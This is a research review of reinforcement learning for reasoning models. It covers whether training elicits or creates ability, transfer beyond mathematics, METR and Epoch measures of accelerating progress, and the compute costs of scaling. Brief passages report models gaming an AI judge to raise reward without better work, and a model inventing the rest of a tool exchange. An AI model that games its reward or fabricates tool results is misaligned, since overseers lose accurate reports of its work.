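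In chess, researchers can look more closely by calculating how likely a model is to choose each legal move. Shen and colleagues did this for the chess models they had used to study pre-training, averaging over 128 chains of thought per puzzle, and compared the models just before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

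A model would choose a move with a probability of 4% about once in 25 tries, but it would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 15,600 tries. The mixture of better and worse habits also helps to explain why the larger chess models kept improving on the first attempt while their pass@16 hardly changed.

### Amplifying, composing and acquiring

Anqi Qu of the University of Oxford argues that the general question has no answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do on a particular task. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes three situations:

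- **Amplification.** The model sometimes produces complete solutions, and training makes them more frequent.
- **Composition.** The model can carry out each step separately but rarely or never puts them together. Training may teach it to do so if it gets at least an occasional success to learn from.
- **Acquisition.** The model lacks one of the steps, so it probably needs examples or more pre-training before reinforcement learning can help.

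Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 58214 into 82145 and then into 12145. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu trained small language models on examples of different parts of the task, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives their first-attempt accuracy on new problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

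| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 examples of combining them | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 examples of combining them | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

After practising the operations separately, both models could perform each of them almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems. Reinforcement learning helped Gemma a great deal but didn't help Qwen, and a third model behaved like Qwen. According to the training logs, Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it enough successes to start learning from.

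The experiment explains how careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions. A group that tests a model on problems it already solves occasionally will mostly find amplification, while a group that picks tasks with very rare successes may find that training expands what the model can do. But the three situations are harder to identify than they look. One version of Qwen had practised moving the digit and had seen 300 combined examples, but had never practised adding three on its own. It failed every separate test of that operation, yet sometimes used it correctly in full solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's accuracy from 0.3% to 17.2%. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that testing the separate steps predicts more than counting full solutions does. Real tasks are also much harder to divide into steps.

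### How far elicitation can go

Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, the gains could be large. Suppose a solution appears once in a million attempts, and each attempt costs 10 cents. Finding it would cost about $100,000, and someone would have to check a million answers to recognise it, so it is useless to nearly everyone. If training makes the solution appear half the time, finding it costs about 20 cents.

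The ceiling also depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model would eventually write every correct proof, as would a program typing at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case on realistic numbers of attempts. But a problem that takes slightly more than 1,000 attempts is then "outside" the model's ability only because the researchers stopped there. As Qu notes, a solution found once in 100,000 attempts and one found once in five both count as amplification, though they are very different problems for a developer.

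Yue and colleagues' own figures show that training left much of the base model's ability unelicited. After training, their models' first-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below what the base model reached with 256 attempts. They take this gap as a sign that the algorithms were poor, but it also suggests that better algorithms could raise first-attempt accuracy a lot without creating any new ability.

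A series of small gains can also reach problems that the model could almost never solve at the start. Suppose a proof needs three techniques, and the model applies each correctly 1% of the time. It will complete the proof once in a million attempts, which is too rare to learn from. But it will succeed once in a hundred attempts at a simpler problem that needs only one of the techniques. If practice on simpler problems raises each technique to 50%, the model will complete the proof one time in eight, and can then practise on the proof itself. This may fail, however. In Qu's results, two of the three models mastered both operations and still could not combine them. A few examples of the combination were enough to get them started.

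Large training runs already work somewhat like this. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that had seen no examples of reasoning by other AI models before its reinforcement learning began. The model attempted each problem up to 128 times, and the developers trained it only on problems it currently solved between 10% and 80% of the time. As the model improved, harder problems came into that range. The developers also raised the maximum answer length in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. After thousands of training steps, the finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

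Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model, after 200 training steps on mathematics, solved about a quarter of the same contest. The comparison is very uneven, because Microsoft's model has about 70 times as many total parameters and was much better prepared. But it shows why a small academic run that levels off is a poor guide to what a large company can achieve. Microsoft AI doesn't report how its base model would do with thousands of attempts, so we can't tell how much of the ability was new. We can't tell this for the systems that proved new theorems in 2026 either. If training only brought out abilities those systems already had, some of those abilities must have been very impressive.

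The elicitation view does reflect a real constraint. When a model never succeeds at a task, developers have to improve the base model, provide examples or find easier versions of the task. The supply of suitable problems and the quality of pre-training therefore matter at least as much as the amount of reinforcement learning.

### Whether the gains carry over to other subjects

Reasoning training relies mostly on mathematics and programming, so it may not help much with anything else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models on other tasks and found that many of the gains in mathematics did not carry over. The training method mattered most. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved elsewhere too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at ordinary tasks such as following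 instructions.

The group then trained the same Qwen base model on mathematics alone, either with reinforcement learning or by imitating a larger model's long solutions. On four tests that need little reasoning, the average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with imitation. One likely reason is that a model changes less when it learns from its own attempts. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did.

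Cheng and colleagues later repeated the reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model, with problems from the same collection, and also ran it on a Gemma model. Their results were more mixed.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
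| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Detecting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The planning row suggests that some of the apparent transfer isn't better reasoning. The two groups got nearly the same score after training, but one measured the untrained model at 10.7% and the other at 54.3%. Most likely, the untrained model could often find the answer but didn't give it in the form one of the tests required. Gemma, which had already learned to follow instructions before this training, gained less on most of these tests, though it also gained little in mathematics.

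*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar effect within mathematics, where most of the early improvement came from giving answers in the right format. Over another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when counting right answers in any format. So reasoning also improved, but the gain was smaller and took longer to appear.

Training can also create bad habits. In one test, the Qwen model had to request five facts about axolotls from a software tool. Before the training, it made one correct request and stopped. Afterwards, it made the same request, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which counted as a failure. Its overall score for using tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor predictor of results on any particular task outside it.

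All these tests have answers that a program can mark, so they don't show whether the gains extend to work without a definite answer, such as writing a persuasive essay or giving sound advice. The lack of progress that Epoch AI found in creative writing is discouraging.

Companies don't seem to be relying on such transfer. Microsoft AI trained three specialized models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model. Where no program could check the work, the developers used another AI model to judge it or a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Meta had more than 1,000 physicians help prepare training data for health questions.

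So developers can apply reinforcement learning to work without a definite answer, but the model can only improve as long as the judge can distinguish better work from worse. Past that point it learns to raise its score without improving its work, as DeepSeek's did. Microsoft AI also mentions filtering out attempts that earned their reward in unwanted ways. A better judge would raise the limit, and today's models are much better judges than DeepSeek's was. But nobody has published a curve for this kind of work comparable to the ones for mathematics, so how far this training can scale is largely unknown.

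## Whether AI has improved faster since reasoning models appeared

Two measures that go back far enough to show how fast the field is improving both rose faster from about 2024 onwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can do. It is harder to show that reasoning was the cause, because comparisons between individual models can show what reasoning training does to a model, but not whether it sped up the whole field.

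### How the two measures work

A single benchmark is a poor record of long-term progress, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) links many benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time:

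$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability, $b$ is a benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. On a made-up benchmark with $b = 140$ and $a = 0.2$, a model with 130 points would score 12%, one with 140 points 50%, and one with 150 points 88%. Each ten-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer on this benchmark by 7.4.

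METR's **time horizon** uses human working time as its scale. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes an average of the successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

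The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it timed were more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project, and its tasks are tidier than most real work.

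If either measure starts to rise more steeply, models have started to gain more per year on the tasks behind it, in the units the researchers chose. The choice of units matters because if the horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours in successive years, progress is accelerating if you count hours but steady if you count doublings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, which makes any claim about acceleration hard to interpret.

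The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found a case of this in METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But when they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. A bend in METR's chart is therefore probably a real change in how fast models improved on these tasks, even if the labels in minutes are less reliable.

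### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI first looked for a change in how fast the record ECI score was rising, using 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores and tried thousands of dates for the point where they met. The lines fit best when they met on April 8, 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

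Seventeen data points are not many for such a fit. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. When Epoch AI drew random samples from its data, two lines fit better than one 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. The same analysis found that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but later, in October 2024.

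Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. The record score for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, while the record for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so this is close to a before-and-after comparison, and the reasoning line also includes any gains from other causes since February 2025.

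Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of models released in the following months. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress had sped up on the first three. Across those three together, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On any single measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so these data cannot determine the exact shape of the speed-up.

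A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Still, all three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

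### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how long the longest horizon took to double and the equivalent growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
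| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The horizon has grown faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but the measured growth rate depends substantially on which set is used. The revision lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, so the measured growth between them became faster. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

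The estimates have also changed as new models have come out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

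Large gains followed soon after. These are METR's estimates on the revised tasks:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
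| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row is from March 2026, after METR fixed a mistake that had raised the results of recent models by up to a quarter, and the rows above it are from before the fix. Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too low.

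All these figures are for software and closely related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. The method works poorly in some fields. On questions about videos, for example, the time a person needs doesn't reliably predict whether a model will succeed.

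### Models that outgrow the tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. It has few such tasks left for the strongest models. The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 of the tasks in the January revision take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

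Near this limit, the result depends heavily on the details of the calculation. METR (2026) tested this on Opus 4.6 by changing all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. This improved the model's results, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve sloped gently to fit a few odd failures on very easy tasks, and a gentler curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them.

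The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive and slow to make. METR would have to write and check a six-week task, then pay several experts to spend six weeks on it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* points out that agents have already written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly. Each would take a person weeks or months. These projects had very clear specifications, so they may have been easier for AI than their length suggests.

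METR extended its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models that are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

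The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Some changes moved the horizons by more than a factor of two, but none moved the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that grows with the length of the task could still change the doubling time, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. The public data are not detailed enough to check this.

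### Whether reasoning caused the speed-up

Epoch AI's best estimate of when the ECI began rising faster is five months before OpenAI released o1, which seems at first too early for reasoning models to explain the change. Even the late end of the interval, August 19, 2024, is about three weeks before the release.

But that fit required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's later lines don't have to meet, and they do show a jump. On the day o1 came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the steeper reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. A fit that forces the lines to meet will therefore put the bend in the first half of 2024 even if nothing changed until o1.

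The earlier analysis also apparently combined Gemini 1.5 Pro's September score with its May date. It lists the model at 132.3 points in May 2024, while the later data give 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for a September version. Replacing that point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves the best date for the bend about five weeks later, to mid-May. That is still four months before o1, so the mistake doesn't explain why the bend comes so early.

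A better objection is that models without reasoning had also started to improve faster. Their average of 6 points a year hides two very different years. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by 0.3 points. Over the next year, up to GPT-4.5, the record among models without reasoning rose by 11.1 points, which is much closer to the pace of reasoning models. (GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, so the first year may not have been quite so flat.)

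METR's results on its older tasks show the same thing. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and eight months later an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes. That is a doubling every 107 days, before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. The updated Sonnet's horizon was also longer than the 22 minutes of o1-preview, the early version of o1, although the intervals overlap.

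Something besides long chains of thought must have helped these models. Better training data may have helped, as may a stronger focus on code and mathematics, which count for a lot in both measures. Some of the models may also have had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers without learning to reason at length. If so, the training method behind reasoning models would also explain part of these models' progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that reinforcement learning, longer answers and spending more on each answer all became common within a few months, so a trend line can't separate their effects.

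Comparing models built on the same base is more informative. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3 133.1 points and R1 139.7, so reasoning training added about 6.6 points, or a year of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's o1 likewise scored far above GPT-4o without predicting text any better. On METR's tasks, however, R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a gain of less than four months at the old rate. The early reasoning models improved much more at answering hard questions than at carrying out long tasks.

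Current models also depend heavily on writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested that model without a chain of thought and put its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were different, so you can't compare this directly with the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, but the difference is very large. Models have also improved quickly at working without a chain of thought. Even 15 minutes is more than the same group had expected, since its earlier median forecast was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

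Reasoning very probably caused most of the jump in late 2024, because comparisons between models with the same base show its effect directly. It probably also caused much of the faster progress since then, but its share is uncertain. Progress among models without reasoning also sped up in 2024, which is good evidence that reasoning was not the only cause.

### A lasting change or a temporary boost

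Even if reasoning caused the speed-up, the faster pace might not last. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning cheaply while it was a small part of training costs, but they can't keep doing so once its share is large.

Suppose other improvements add 6 points a year to the ECI, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 4. If companies make such an increase every six months, the total is 14 points a year. If they later make one only every two years, because reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the whole training budget, the total falls to 8. The earlier gains remain, but progress returns to nearly its old pace. On the other reading, the faster pace continues because better methods and base models keep making reinforcement learning more productive.

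Epoch AI's data show no clear slowdown up to mid-2026. The record score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. No model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, which left the record two points below the trend, well within the usual variation. The data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Progress may have sped up a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. For the public version, Anthropic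 removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the argument.

The evidence from public models is weaker. If you split Epoch AI's data at GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, the pace rises from 12.8 points a year to 18.2. But it barely changes if you split the data at GPT-5, released two months earlier, and the 18.2 figure falls to about 14 if you include the weeks without a new record up to mid-August. A few months of data are not enough to measure the pace reliably. Mowshowitz also notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

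If the speedup were temporary, progress should have slowed, but it had not by mid-2026, and METR's evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the opposite. This doesn't prove that scaling reinforcement learning still brings the same gains. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall seven times faster in early 2026, and AI now does part of the research. Either change could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reasoning.

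## How early the paradigm is and how much room is left

"Early" can mean that companies have spent little on reasoning compared with what they could spend, that models perform far below the level the method can reach, or that the methods are still crude. These don't have to go together. A program that plays Hex on a very small board reaches perfect play after very little training, so its developer could spend a thousand times more and gain nothing. A model can also still be improving quickly after a company has spent heavily on it. And when a model stops improving because its training recipe is poor, it needs a better recipe rather than more spending.

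### Two predictions from 2025

The best-known claim that reasoning is at an early stage comes from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. He described "a powerful new paradigm that is early on the scaling curve", mainly because spending was still low. He wrote that every company was spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars, and then billions. He added that the industry was at a "crossover point", where several companies could make a good reasoning model if they started from a strong base model. He expected this to end soon, as everyone moved up the curve.

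In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long the easy growth could last. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and had released the two models four months apart. The largest training runs of the time took a little over $10^{26}$ FLOP in total, and that total was growing about fourfold a year. Suppose reinforcement learning started at $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and kept growing tenfold every four months. It would catch up with the total after

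$$t = \frac{\log_{10}\left(10^{26} / (6 \times 10^{23})\right)}{3 - \log_{10} 4} \approx \frac{2.2}{2.4} \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

The 3 is the number of tenfold increases per year in reinforcement learning, and $\log_{10} 4$ is the corresponding number for the total. You's own answer was "perhaps within a year". After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the whole training budget, and he thought progress in reasoning might slow too.

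### How much companies spend on reinforcement learning

People quote both 20% and 3.75% for the compute used in R1's reasoning training as a share of pre-training compute. The 20% figure comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which Ege Erdil wrote soon after the release. DeepSeek had not yet published how many attempts the model made in each training step, so he borrowed the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 problems with 64 attempts at each. He estimated about 2 trillion tokens and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, against $3 \times 10^{24}$ for pre-training. Erdil called the borrowed numbers his biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, which is 128 times fewer attempts per step than he had assumed.

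The 3.75% from Khatri and colleagues is based on chip time. R1-Zero took about 100,000 chip-hours, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 for pre-training. If you instead compare arithmetic, using Erdil's formula and the disclosed number of attempts, the share is about 0.2%. The shares differ because, on these numbers, the chips did roughly 1% of the arithmetic they were capable of during reinforcement learning, compared with 23% during pre-training. Companies pay for chip time, so 3.75% is the better guide to cost.

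OpenAI has never said how much compute it used to train o1 or o3. Even the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 comes from a chart whose horizontal axis OpenAI didn't explain. Josh You argues that the axis must show only the compute used for reinforcement learning, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with that little compute in total would barely have been able to do mathematics.

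In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the companies' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that, on Ord's reading, showed about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close. Kourabi and Patel give lower estimates for Google and the Chinese developer Qwen. They estimate that all later training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as its pre-training. They think Google used more for Gemini 3, though still less than its rivals. They put Qwen at around 5% in January 2026.

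The clearest disclosures of 2026 come from Cursor, the code-editor company. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from early in the year, reports that Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for Composer 1, on the same base model. Post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute. The rest went into Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Cursor started from.

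| Model | Later training compared with pre-training | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% | Chip-hours, reinforcement learning only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Under 5% | All later training, an outside estimate |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 100% | Reinforcement learning, read from a chart |
| Composer 1.5, early 2026 | Over 100% | All later training |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | About 570% | Cursor's training compared with Moonshot's |

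The last figure probably overstates the share of reinforcement learning, because Cursor also continued Kimi's pre-training on a large collection of code. A high share may just mean that the base model took little compute to pre-train. A low share doesn't mean that a model reasons badly. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 with reinforcement learning that used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, but it had first learned from R1's chains of thought.

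You's forecast about compute came true for xAI within two months and for Cursor within a year. Google moved more slowly than he predicted, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough to check the forecast against them. The slowdown he thought might follow had not appeared by mid-2026.

Amodei was right that spending would rise quickly. Xiaomi's 2026 run cost $2.6 million, well above the sums he said were enough for huge gains. According to Ord, xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, using all of them for a month would cost about $290 million, so xAI's reinforcement learning probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

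The crossover point has lasted longer than Amodei expected, at least in programming. The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Cursor could do this because someone else had published a strong base model, which is the condition Amodei named. But Cursor is now training a much larger model on one of the world's biggest clusters, so keeping up seems to be getting more expensive.

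### When cheap scaling ended

Ord's argument about cost needs only a little arithmetic. Let pre-training cost 1 and reinforcement learning cost $r$. If a company uses ten times as much reinforcement learning and changes nothing else, the total cost of training grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Total cost of training multiplies by |
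|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

Reinforcement learning was therefore cheap to scale only because companies were already spending far more on pre-training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning never became better value in itself, and on Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, it always brought smaller gains than a tenfold increase in answer length.

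Ord estimates that by November 2025 companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by about 500,000. He thinks it would take an increase on that scale to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. For xAI, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five new data centres of 200,000 chips each. Jones's measurements on Hex imply a lower estimate of 50,000 times, but xAI would still need a quarter of a data centre for each chip. Nobody can build that, so reinforcement learning can't supply another gain of that size through compute alone unless its returns have improved a great deal.

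Cheap scaling ended gradually, and at different times for different companies. At a share of 10%, another tenfold increase nearly doubles the cost of training, which a company can't ignore but may well accept. At 100%, the same increase is a major investment. xAI had reached 100% by July 2025 and Cursor by early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic probably reached it between mid-2025 and mid-2026, though this is a guess from Ord's remark that they were close. Google may have had a cheap step left at the start of 2026. A company that downloads its base model, as Cursor did, has hardly any cheap period, because it has no pre-training bill of its own.

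Reinforcement learning can keep growing after this point, but more slowly. If it grows with the training budget, at You's rate of fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. It also competes with pre-training for money, since a tenfold increase in either now costs the same.

The final training run is only part of a company's research spending, which makes the arithmetic look somewhat less severe. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI's final runs became 5.5 times as expensive and everything else stayed the same, its research compute would cost 43% more,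 which is affordable. But You (2025) warned that companies might need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. If those experiments have to grow along with the final run, the whole budget would also become 5.5 times as large.

### Tasks to practise on

Each reinforcement learning task needs a starting situation, the tools a model may use, and a way to check the result. Developers call these three parts together an **environment**.

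Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, automatically turns changes that programmers proposed to existing software into programming tasks. A language model writes instructions for installing the software as it was before the change, and the software's own tests are run before and after the change. A task is usable only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the change breaks nothing else. The 450,000 proposed changes yielded 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

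A large run gets through that many tasks quickly. At Xiaomi's rate of 1,568 problems per step, DeepSeek's whole collection would last 16 steps. Developers can repeat tasks, as Khatri and colleagues did with their 53,000 problems, but only until the model has mastered them.

According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor selected and created harder ones throughout the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model then has to rebuild the feature and is rewarded based on the program's original tests. Cursor also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and check new environments. In programming, better models therefore help make the tasks for their successors, and a model that has mastered its current tasks may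 still improve with harder ones. Composer 2.5 still failed more than a third of the tasks on Cursor's own benchmark, as did Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

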